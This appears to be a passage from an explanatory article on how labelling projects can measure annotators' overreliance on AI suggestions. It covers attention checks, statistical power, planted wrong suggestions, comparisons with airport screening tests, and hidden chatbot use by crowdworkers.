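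Later studies mostly did not find such effects on ordinary survey questions. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues found that a check did not change people's tendency to take shortcuts, such as choosing the first reasonable option in a list. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) found no evidence that checks altered people's answers on a management questionnaire, and Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021), in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, found that merely seeing an instructed-answer check made no difference to later answers. *The Impact of Attentiveness Interventions on Survey Data* (2025) reported that interventions such as a factual question about the study had some effect on how attentive people were.

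Labelling falls between the puzzles and an ordinary survey. The late-bus message has a tempting wrong answer, especially with "praise" suggested beneath it. An obvious trap question could make annotators more suspicious of that suggestion. If everyone in an experiment gets the same checks, the assisted and unassisted groups would both become more careful, but the change might matter more for the assisted group, because only that group sees suggestions. The experiment would then underestimate how much annotators rely on suggestions in projects without such checks. Understanding checks that look like ordinary items should carry less of this risk, because annotators who do not notice a test have no reason to change how they work.

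## What does a passed check show about overreliance, and what does it miss?

Labelling projects usually use understanding checks to decide whose work to keep. Schroeder and colleagues also used theirs to compare groups. Their assisted annotators reported a better understanding of the task than the control group did, but people can feel they understand a task better while understanding it less. If the suggestions had caused this, the assisted groups should have failed more checks. Across the New York groups, annotators failed 11.6% of the checks, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups.

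Schroeder and colleagues write that this may provide "at least basic assurance" that suggestions did not immediately make people rely on them so much that they no longer understood the basic task. Later in the paper, they make the stronger claim that task understanding was constant across conditions.

Annotators can have a low failure rate on attention checks without judging the items for themselves. They can pass a check by copying the AI suggestion, or they can judge the check items properly and copy the suggestions on everything else.

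### How copying can pass a check

Schroeder and colleagues built their checks from excerpts that nearly everyone in a pilot had labelled the same way. Such items are easy for people and probably for models too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this with texts from 14 political science studies. Three PhD students and 13 language models followed the same instructions to answer a yes-or-no question about each text. The researchers then compared the models' answers with one student's, separating the texts on which the other two students agreed from those on which they disagreed.

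In the seven tasks on which the students were most consistent, the models matched the student's answer 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

In the more consistent tasks, copying an average model's answers instead of judging the texts would have changed 11% of the student's labels on the clear texts and 34% on the disputed ones. A project that selects its check items for agreement leaves out the disputed texts, where copying would change the student's labels about three times as often.

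GPT-4 may have missed the expected label on some check items in the New York task, because choosing among 20 labels is harder for a model than answering a yes-or-no question. But it gave the label for incentives to 15 of the 200 excerpts, while the unassisted crowd gave it to only 4, so it would probably have suggested that label for the check item in which a speaker describes receiving $100 for getting vaccinated.

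All of this matters only if the check items came with suggestions, which Schroeder and colleagues do not report. If they did, copying would have affected the failure rate roughly as follows:

failure rate = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)f

Here c is the share of check items on which annotators copy the suggestion, s is the share of check items with a correct suggestion, and f is the failure rate when annotators judge for themselves. Suppose f is 12% and s is 90%. A group that never copies fails 12% of the checks, a group that copies half the time fails 11%, and a group that always copies fails 10%. If a group went from judging every item to copying every suggestion, its failure rate would fall by two percentage points.

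The checks would be more sensitive to copying if the model were often wrong on them. If its suggestions were right on only 70% of the check items, copying half the time would raise the failure rate from 12% to 21%. But the model will rarely do that badly when a project picks the clearest items it can find.

Checks that look for a single expected label may also miss some overreliance. New York annotators could tick several labels, and Schroeder and colleagues do not say whether an annotator who ticked the expected label and several others passed the check. If that counted as a pass, someone could have passed after accepting three wrong suggestions along with the right one. A project can detect this by also choosing labels that clearly do not apply to the check item, and counting the check as failed if an annotator ticks any of them.

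### Being able to do the task and doing it every time

An annotator who judges a check item properly may still accept the suggestion on the next item, perhaps because it is harder or because the model seems more likely to be right. Two recent experiments on AI advice show how often people follow wrong advice after passing a check. In both, people chose between two answers with an AI's help, though neither was a labelling project.

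In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI gave advice on each car and was right 75% of the time. Before starting, participants had to pass a comprehension check with three or four questions about the task and the AI's advice. The researchers excluded 12 people who failed it twice, and made everyone else look at each car for at least 20 seconds before moving on.

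The people who passed still rejected only 35% to 44% of the wrong advice, depending on how the researchers presented it. People would probably have made some of these errors without advice, but no group in the experiment worked without it. That is unlikely to explain the differences between the presentations, though. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photos and its specifications. Adding the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice rejected from 42% to 36%. The comprehension check could not have revealed this difference, because everyone in both groups had passed it.

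In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave students 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They mixed in three attention checks that looked like the other questions but were much easier. One asked how many "r"s are in "strawberry". In the first experiment, participants answered 96% of the checks correctly. The real questions were so hard that a separate group of students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

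Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it still persuaded them 48% of the time if they hadn't learned the correct answers to the earlier questions, compared with 21% if they had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

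These checks came before any advice, so they could show only that people were paying attention at the start. They were also so easy that passing them did not show whether people could spot a bad argument about probability. An understanding check that uses a clear case has the same limitation. For example, many of Beck and colleagues' participants could compare a figure with a table but did not recognise errors that depended on the task's rules.

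Attention checks can fail to identify poor annotators even when no AI is giving advice. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used checks with instructions to select particular answers. One annotator passed them but hardly agreed with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). The researchers excluded this person too. The annotator may have read the comments differently, but either way the checks did not reveal the disagreement.

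A different design can separate the ability to do a task from the influence of suggestions. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants worked in one session without AI and in another with it. In the AI session, they recorded a decision on each item before they saw the AI's output, and could then revise it. This allows two comparisons:

- **Decisions before the AI's output, compared with decisions in the session without AI.** If the decisions in the AI session are less accurate, something about working in that session has made people perform worse, even before they see the output.
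- **Decisions before and after the AI's output.** Any change happens within a single item, so differences between the sessions cannot explain it.

Understanding checks without suggestions are closer to the first comparison, while the second addresses overreliance. The study makes the second comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the items a person got right at one point and wrong at the other. Suppose people correct 8 wrong answers after seeing the AI's output but change 20 right answers to wrong ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the output probably made their answers worse.

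The study used no attention checks, but the researchers tested whether their results held up when they excluded answers given in under three seconds in the session without AI. Asking for a first answer changes the task, but it gives much more direct evidence of influence than an understanding check does.

### What two checks can show about one annotator

Each annotator in the New York experiment had only two checks. If suggestions on the check items are right 90% of the time, an annotator who always copies them has an 81% chance of passing both checks, slightly higher than the chance of about 78% for an annotator who judges each item and fails 11.6% of checks.

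Passing is therefore almost no evidence of whether an annotator copies the AI's suggestions or judges for themselves. If 30% of annotators copy every suggestion and the rest judge for themselves, copiers make up 31% of those who pass both checks. More checks of the same kind would not help. With ten checks, a copier would pass all of them 35% of the time, and an annotator who judges for themselves would do so 29% of the time.

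Checks without suggestions would also fail to identify someone who copies the AI's suggestion on every ordinary item, because that person may still be able to judge an easy item alone.

Using only a few checks can also be unfair to careful people. In the TikTok study, annotators had to pass at least 80% of their attention checks, and the researchers excluded one who had passed two out of three. With only three checks, a single mistake puts an annotator below 80%.

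### Could the experiment have detected a difference?

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small to find one. Schroeder and colleagues do not report how large a difference in failure rates they could have detected, but it can be roughly estimated from the design.

Each group had about 50 annotators with two checks each, or around 100 answers. Suppose the control group's true failure rate is 12%, and the researchers compare it with one assisted group at the usual 5% significance level. Their chance of finding a significant difference depends on the assisted group's true failure rate:

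| True failure rate with suggestions | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 10% |
| 20% | about 34% |
| 25% | about 67% |
| 30% | about 89% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% power). Here, that requires a failure rate of between 27% and 28% in the assisted group, more than twice the control group's. If suggestions had raised the failure rate from 12% to 20%, the experiment would probably have failed to detect the increase.

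The estimate is somewhat optimistic because it treats each person's two answers as independent, when someone who fails one check is probably more likely to fail the other. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.3, 100 answers are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the failure rate has to reach about 30% for 80% power. Combining the four assisted New York groups and comparing them with the control group would lower the required rate to about 24%, if the answers are independent.

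Even if both groups failed exactly 12 of their 100 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +9 percentage points. The data would be consistent with no effect, but also with suggestions having raised the failure rate from 12% to 20%.

To support a claim that the groups performed about equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter, and looks for evidence against that. It works in three steps:

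1. Before seeing the results, the researchers decide how large a difference they can tolerate, such as 5 percentage points.
2. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups.
3. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

With 100 answers per group and both groups at 12%, the interval would extend about 7.6 points on either side of zero, so the New York experiment could not have passed this test with any results near that rate. A study would need about 720 answers per group, or 360 annotators with two checks each, to have an 80% chance of passing if the groups truly did not differ.

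The margin is a practical judgement about how much worse the annotators' understanding could get before the labels suffered. A margin of 15 points would be easy to meet, but it would allow the failure rate to more than double.

Mishra and colleagues show how to report a comparison that may be too small to settle a question. They calculated that their main comparisons had 80% power to detect a 3.7-percentage-point difference in accuracy. They treat smaller observed differences as limits on how large an effect might be, "not as evidence of absence". Schroeder and colleagues word their finding about basic assurance with similar care, but they are less careful when they later describe understanding as constant.

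A larger experiment would solve only the statistical problem. If 360 annotators per group did equally well on the checks, researchers could be fairly confident that suggestions had not changed performance on those easy items. They still wouldn't know how often people copied suggestions on the other items.

### The checks stayed flat while the labels moved

In the same experiment, when New York annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, the share that a majority of the crowd adopted rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%. These annotators took the understanding checks while labelling, and their failure rate was not significantly different from the control group's. A project with only the check results would have had no reason to suspect that the suggestions had changed so many labels.

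Low statistical power cannot fully explain this. An increase of more than 40 percentage points in the failure rate would have been obvious even with 100 answers per group. If the suggestions had affected the checks nearly as much as they affected the labels, the researchers would have noticed.

A better explanation is that the check items were unlike most of the data. In the pilot, about nine in ten annotators chose the expected label on the New York check items. If nine in ten people would choose a label, all five members of a crowd will choose it about 59% of the time. In the unassisted New York crowds, only 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels were chosen by all five members. Most suggestions were therefore much more open to dispute than the check items, and could influence people more easily.

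The shift in the labels isn't necessarily overreliance, since the model's reading of an ambiguous excerpt may have been as good as the annotators'. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when a careful person and a capable model disagree, the cause is often an unclear text or codebook rather than an error by either. When they clarified the instructions for one task, agreement between the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement between the students and most of the newer models also rose.

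But the checks cannot show whether the shift was good or bad. The failure rate on easy items would probably stay flat if the suggestions reminded people of labels they had missed, but it could also stay flat if people copied plausible suggestions without much thought.

### What the checks are good for

Understanding checks are cheap. Schroeder and colleagues paid annotators $12 an hour, so two check items cost about 36 to 61 cents per annotator, or $18 to $30 for a group of 50. An unassisted control group of 50, working 35 minutes each, costs about $350 in wages. That is still modest for a research project, and a control group shows far more about the influence of suggestions, but a large commercial project may not want to label much of its data twice.

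The checks can also reveal whether many annotators have stopped reading the items. Suppose suggestions had led 30% of the assisted annotators to stop reading and tick labels at random, and these people failed every check. The failure rate would have risen from 12% to about 38%, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. The flat failure rate is decent evidence that nothing this drastic happened, provided the check items had no suggestions. If they did, the evidence is weaker, because people who had stopped reading could have passed by copying the suggestions.

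A rise in failed checks would have been more informative than the flat rate. Annotators have few good reasons to choose anything other than the expected label on an easy item, so a sharp increase in one group would strongly suggest that something had gone wrong with the task.

Checks also help remove careless participants, whose answers can hide real effects. If a fifth of the people in every group click at random, the average difference between the groups shrinks by about a fifth. Jones and colleagues excluded 14 of the 140 people in their first experiment for missing at least one of the three attention checks.

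Removing these people also makes evidence of overreliance more convincing. If an experiment finds that people often follow wrong advice, the reason may be that many of them did not read the questions or understand the task. That explanation is much less plausible for Jones and colleagues' participants, who had passed all three attention checks, or for Mishra and colleagues' participants, who had passed a comprehension check and spent at least 20 seconds on each car.

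## Do deliberately wrong suggestions make a better test?

Since annotators can pass ordinary attention checks by copying the AI's suggestions, a project may plant deliberately wrong suggestions and see whether people reject them. This tests overreliance far more directly. But the project has to plant enough errors to learn something, and planting too many could make annotators more watchful than they are in their normal work.

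### How to plant an error

A labelling team can run the test in four steps:

1. Choose items with known labels, such as messages that several experts labelled the same way without seeing suggestions.
2. Attach a wrong suggestion that the model could plausibly have made. For the message about the late bus and the lovely driver, "praise" is plausible and "question" is not.
3. Mix these items in among the ordinary ones, with the same layout and wording.
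4. Count how often annotators accept the wrong suggestions.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes the same kind of test for AI systems in general. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes a system's output worse, by editing it or instructing the model to give bad answers. The organisation then checks whether people follow the advice on problems they would have solved better alone.

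The team also has to show the same items without suggestions to some randomly chosen annotators, so that it can subtract the errors people would have made anyway.

An attention check catches people who are not reading. A planted error also catches people who read the message and doubt the suggestion but defer to the model anyway. Accepting a planted error doesn't show which group a person belongs to, so ordinary checks are still useful alongside planted errors.

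Qualified people miss many planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

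### Correcting a count with known answers

Items with known answers can also show how many errors a reviewer has missed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used them to estimate how many labels are wrong in two collections of images that are difficult for image-recognition models. One volunteer judged whether the labels on 400 images were correct, wrong or unclear. Guo mixed in 30 controls from ImageNet, 15 with correct labels and 15 with wrong ones, choosing images on which two earlier relabelling projects agreed.

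The volunteer saw no AI output, so this was not a test of overreliance, but annotators reviewing suggestions also have to judge whether a proposed label is right. The volunteer reached a decision on 29 of the 30 controls. They called 4 of the 14 wrong labels correct, a miss rate of 29%, and did not call any of the right labels wrong. Guo also repeated 20 items, and the volunteer's answers matched on all 12 that they decided both times, so measuring consistency alone would not have revealed the errors.

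These error rates make it possible to correct the volunteer's count. The labels a reviewer calls wrong are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

observed share = true share × (1 − misses) + (1 − true share) × false alarms

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms − misses)

Suppose the transit agency's annotators reject 20% of the model's suggestions, and their error rates on the controls match those of Guo's volunteer. The true share of wrong suggestions is then 0.20 / 0.71, or about 28%. In a batch of 1,000 messages, the annotators would reject 200 suggestions and accept about 80 wrong ones.

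The corrected figures can be very uncertain because they depend on error rates estimated from the controls. In one of Guo's two collections, the volunteer marked 41% of the labels from sources other than ImageNet as wrong. The corrected figure is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 90%. Missing 4 of 14 errors is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 8% to 58%, which would put the agency's corrected figure of 28% anywhere between 22% and 48%. Zero false alarms on 15 right labels is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 18%, in which case only about 4% of the agency's suggestions would be wrong.

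The formula also assumes that people miss errors on ordinary items as often as they do on the controls. This assumption can fail badly, as Guo's work with two AI judges shows. Guo measured the judges' error rates on several sets of images, then used those rates to correct the judges' verdicts on a different sample, in which 32% of the labels were wrong. The error rates from one set gave an estimate of 32%, but those from two others gave 6% and 14%.

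### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose an annotator rejects all of 30 planted errors. That person might still accept about 10% of such errors in the long run, because someone with a 10% acceptance rate would get through 30 without accepting any about 4% of the time. More generally, if an annotator accepts none of n planted errors, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by n. Results in the middle of the scale are even less precise:

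| Planted errors | Highest plausible acceptance rate if none accepted | Plausible range if half accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 19–81% |
| 30 | 10% | 31–69% |
| 100 | 3% | 40–60% |
| 300 | 1% | 44–56% |

Each annotator in the New York experiment labelled about 20 excerpts, so 30 planted errors would not have fitted. A project can instead give three planted errors to each of 100 people. This gives a fairly precise rate for the group, though somewhat less precise than the table suggests, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. It doesn't identify which annotators rely too much on the model.

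### Fake threats and rare targets

Airports already test their screeners this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport they studied found 88% of the inserted images.

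Projection is also meant to make threats less rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated this with searches for tools among other objects. People missed 10% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did.

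*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that later researchers have found the same effect with road hazards, baggage and medical images. The effect was especially large in an airport-scanner game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. There are exceptions, such as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rarer targets, possibly because the task was easy.

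Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants correct their previous answer, and this group's miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, with no significant effect of rarity. Many participants had apparently seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. This may apply mainly to quick, simple searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work on harder searches where letting people correct mistakes did not help. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses to lapses of attention.

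None of these experiments involved reviewing labels, and an annotator reading a short message doesn't have to search for a hidden object. Still, repeatedly accepting good suggestions is a lot like reporting "no threat" for bag after bag. If the effect carries over, annotators could miss most of a good model's errors even if they catch most of a poor model's.

### Why planting errors changes what it measures

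If people miss errors more often when errors are rare, planting extra ones should make them better at finding errors, and the test would then no longer measure their normal performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) observed this improvement in four experiments, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes, and they found more of the targets in ordinary displays during blocks where the researchers had mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In the last experiment, their detection rate rose from 69% to 74%. Even students who got no feedback, and so could not tell the planted displays from the rest, became better at finding the letter planted most often.

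The students in Becker and colleagues' experiments didn't raise more false alarms, but people in harder tasks may. Chen and Howe had participants look for simulated tumours and planted enough extra ones to raise their frequency from 4% to 44%. Participants found more of the tumours than under a procedure in which two people read each image, but they also reported more that were not there. The equivalent in labelling would be to reject more suggestions, both right and wrong.

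Annotators also have a sensible reason to check more when errors are common. With a model that is right 95% of the time, an annotator paid ten cents per right label gained only 0.3 cents per message by checking. If planted errors reduce the share of right suggestions to 85%, the gain rises to 1.3 cents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this reasoning on an AI reviewer of financial summaries, with costs that made checking every line worthwhile once the error rate passed 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the predicted pattern. People may respond differently, especially if nobody tells them the error rate.

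Planting many errors makes annotators unusually careful, but planting only a few provides little evidence about any one person. This dilemma gets worse as models improve. Suppose the agency plants 30 errors among 200 messages. If the model is right 95% of the time, annotators see about four times as many wrong suggestions as they normally would. If it is right 99% of the time, they see about 16 times as many.

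To limit the distortion, the agency could plant errors only as often as the model makes them, so that annotators see about twice the usual number. The table shows how much work one person would have to do to encounter 30 planted errors at that rate, if each item takes 54 seconds, the average for unassisted annotators in the New York experiment:

| Model's accuracy | Items needed | Working time |
|---|---|---|
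| 90% | 300 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 600 | 9 hours |
| 99% | 3,000 | 45 hours |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 450 hours |

Testing individual labellers this way becomes impractical when the model is very accurate. A large project can still measure its labellers as a group, because 30,000 items spread over several hundred people is not unusual. At 99.9% accuracy, accepting every suggestion leaves one wrong label in a thousand, so the errors labellers miss do little damage to the dataset's overall accuracy. Those errors matter more if the dataset is supposed to be an independent check on the model.

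### Are the planted errors like the real ones?

A project can make its annotators look careful or careless by choosing how obvious the planted errors are. Experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points on the rating scale, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

Airports have this problem too. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed objects at impossible angles, and others showed threats where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. But screeners who do well on projected images also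 do well in certification tests, so the hit rate can still help to compare screeners.

For labelling, the safest way to get planted errors is to run the model on items with known labels and keep the suggestions it gets wrong. Beck and colleagues did something similar, writing their suggestions to resemble earlier model errors. Including different kinds of errors also matters. When Becker and colleagues had students search for two letters but planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. If the transit agency's planted errors are all complaints labelled as praise, annotators may learn to watch for those and get no better at catching questions labelled as complaints.

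The team must also be sure that its planted errors are errors, because the measured overreliance can depend on it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* measured an overreliance rate of 15.6% using the original labels for all 50 images, and 11.4% after excluding the 23 ambiguous ones. An independent set of labels then changed the verdict on five of the remaining 27 images, which reclassified 101 decisions from overreliance to appropriate and 51 from appropriate to overreliance.

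Using only clear cases avoids such mistakes. But a good model's real errors are likely to be on harder items, so a high catch rate on clear cases is weak evidence that annotators would catch those errors.

### Wrong labels, deception and pay

Every planted error an annotator accepts becomes a wrong label in the dataset. The team knows the right answer, so it can replace the label or remove the item before anyone uses the data. Effects on other items are harder to undo. Annotators may learn how to apply the codebook partly from the suggestions, and someone who sees "praise" suggested for several complaints may start labelling complaints as praise. Revealing each planted error immediately, as airports do, would prevent this, but it would also remind annotators that they are being tested.

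Planted errors usually involve some deception. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants had to think of alternative uses for an object with the help of AI suggestions. The researchers did not tell them that ten of the suggestions were impossible, and measured overreliance by how many of the ten each participant submitted. Chen and Howe, in contrast, told participants about the planted tumours, because they did not think a clinic could deceive professional radiologists. The people running a labelling project could tell annotators at the start that some suggestions will be wrong, without saying that any were planted. This warning is incomplete but honest, and true of any model, but it may itself make annotators more careful.

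Planting wrong suggestions can also reduce annotators' pay. If the transit agency pays ten cents for each right label and plants 30 errors among 200 messages, an annotator who trusts the suggestions can lose $3 of a possible $20 because of mistakes the agency introduced. *Tailored to you* avoided this by paying everyone the full bonus afterwards. A project could likewise pay for every planted item regardless of the answer, and use the results to retrain annotators.

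### Withholding suggestions at random

For a subjective question, such as whether a message sounds sarcastic, the team can't plant a wrong suggestion. It could still suggest "sarcastic" to half of the annotators and "not sarcastic" to the other half. If 55% of the first group and 20% of the second call the message sarcastic, the suggestions have a large influence, whichever answer is better. But then neither group's labels are much use as independent judgments.

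A simpler option is to have the model label every item but hide its suggestions on a random subset. The team can then compare how often annotators agree with the model when they see its suggestions and when they don't. The difference is how much seeing suggestions changes agreement from the unassisted baseline, and measuring it doesn't require a separate control group.

In the earlier transit example with a yes-or-no question, assisted annotators agreed with the model on 92% of messages and unassisted annotators on 73%, a difference of 19 percentage points. If the agency hid the suggestions on 100 of 1,000 messages, it could measure this difference to within about 9 points.

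Withholding suggestions doesn't give labellers false information or add wrong labels. It also doesn't require known answers, and it gives the project a sample of labels that people produced without seeing the model's answer. Hiding a tenth of the suggestions loses only about a tenth of any time they save. Withholding is probably the better test for subjective tasks, where people often disagree with the model when working alone.

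Comparing agreement with the model with and without suggestions is a much less sensitive test when the model is very accurate and the task is factual. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, people working alone are right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they would agree with the model about 94% of the time without seeing its answer, so even annotators who copied everything would raise agreement by only 6 points. Most of that increase would come from corrected mistakes. Annotators may therefore be copying even if the difference is small, and a large difference doesn't show that the suggestions did harm. Planted errors are more informative on both points, because copying a wrong suggestion always produces a wrong label.

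Items without suggestions may also differ slightly from unassisted work. Annotators can see that the suggestion is missing and may take more care, or they may apply a reading of the codebook picked up from earlier suggestions. The second effect would make the measured influence too small, because the model would have shaped the labels on these items too. A separate group that never sees suggestions avoids both problems but requires more annotators.

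## Do the checks still work when annotators use their own AI tools?

A group that never sees a project's suggestions is an unassisted baseline only if its members don't get help elsewhere. An annotator can give a passenger's message to a chatbot, ask for a label and enter the answer. The project records the label but not the chatbot's suggestion, so its staff can't tell whether the annotator had advice or count how often they followed it. Schroeder and colleagues could measure adoption because they knew which labels they had shown to each annotator.

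Hidden AI use in a control group makes suggestions look less influential than they are. In the transit example, seeing suggestions raised annotators' agreement with the model from 73% to 92%. If 30% of the supposedly unassisted group had copied every label from the same model, that group's agreement would have been 81%, and the difference would have been 11 percentage points instead of 19.

### Chatbots in paid labelling work

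The most direct reports of AI use in labelling concern people who help train chatbots. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors on OpenAI projects who lost their jobs for using AI. Such work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. One contractor said that people "are let go for it all the time", and another shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it prohibits the use of language models and removes anyone it confirms has used one. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarises a New Scientist investigation that found many paid AI trainers using AI in their work.

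These accounts show that annotators use their own AI tools even where contracts forbid it, but not how often. Cox's sources were a handful of anonymous workers, who could only know about colleagues careless enough to get caught. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and AI-style punctuation, which can appear in written comments but not in ratings or labels.

Keeping AI out doesn't guarantee careful work either. Another contractor told Cox that they paid no attention and chose responses at random, or picked the worst one on purpose.

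### Estimates from surveys and writing tasks

Most attempts to measure undisclosed AI use rely on written answers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used language models for 33% to 46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), 168 Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts. A classifier judged 55% of the summaries synthetic when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker had not. About half had copied text, so roughly a third of all the summaries were judged synthetic. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so workers probably used AI more on these tasks than they would when clicking on labels.

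Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy. They recruited 250 people in the US in July and August 2025, all with approval ratings above 98%, and ran it in five versions:

| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
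| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 84% |
| 5 minutes, pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27% |

Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they had copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They had to use different criteria for the last version because nobody could paste. They had no ground truth for AI use in any version, so these are rates of suspected use. Some of the Mechanical Turk figure may also reflect a few people running many accounts, since 41% of participants in the ordinary version there had closely related internet addresses.

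Other recent estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study by Gordon and colleagues that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built its detector, which outside researchers can't test. The study also looked for surveys that software had completed, whereas Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for even one open answer. Only Xu and Malkin's definition would include someone who reads every question and asks a chatbot about a few. That person is the closest equivalent to an annotator who overrelies on suggestions.

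The platforms differ too much for a single rate of AI use to be useful for labelling. A project that recruits on Prolific should probably expect a small share of people to use AI on a short task, though the share could be much larger if the work is long or dull.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. Almost all of the 44 had expected this, and 31 had taken precautions, including warning workers about AI use (21) and using attention checks (19). Nobody knows how much AI use there would have been without the precautions, so the survey doesn't show that they failed. The survey may also have attracted researchers who were already worried about AI use, and nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill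 in parts of it.

### What a passed check means now

Current AI systems pass ordinary attention checks, so a pass no longer shows that a person did the work. Some of the better check designs have the same weakness. An easy item without a suggestion was supposed to show whether annotators could label it on their own, but they can now get the label from a chatbot. Planted errors are also affected. If the project suggests "praise" for the message about the late bus and the annotator's chatbot answers "complaint", the annotator may reject the planted error without having read the message, and the project would wrongly record this as vigilance.

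Strict checks could even increase the share of AI-written labels in a dataset. Suppose 20% of annotators hand everything to a chatbot that passes every check, and the others do their own work and pass each check 90% of the time. If the project keeps only people who pass all four of its checks, it loses about a third of the honest annotators and none of the chatbot users, who then make up 28% of the remaining annotators. Gordon and colleagues' results suggest this is a realistic concern, because the chatbots they tested did better than people on nearly all their measures of data quality.

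Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three commercial chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. If so, the question still caught careless participants.

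The difference between suspected users and other participants could also come from the platforms they were recruited on. The reported percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific, so comparing the two groups is almost the same as comparing the two platforms. Mechanical Turk had problems with careless answers long before chatbots. Under either explanation, a failed check is still a good reason to look at someone's work.

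### Do records of behaviour help?

Copying and pasting was Xu and Malkin's most useful signal, but much of it is unavailable in a labelling task because annotators click on a label and have nothing to paste. A project could still record that someone copied an item's text, but they may have wanted to translate it or look up a word. In the survey, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, which is why Xu and Malkin required a more specific pattern.

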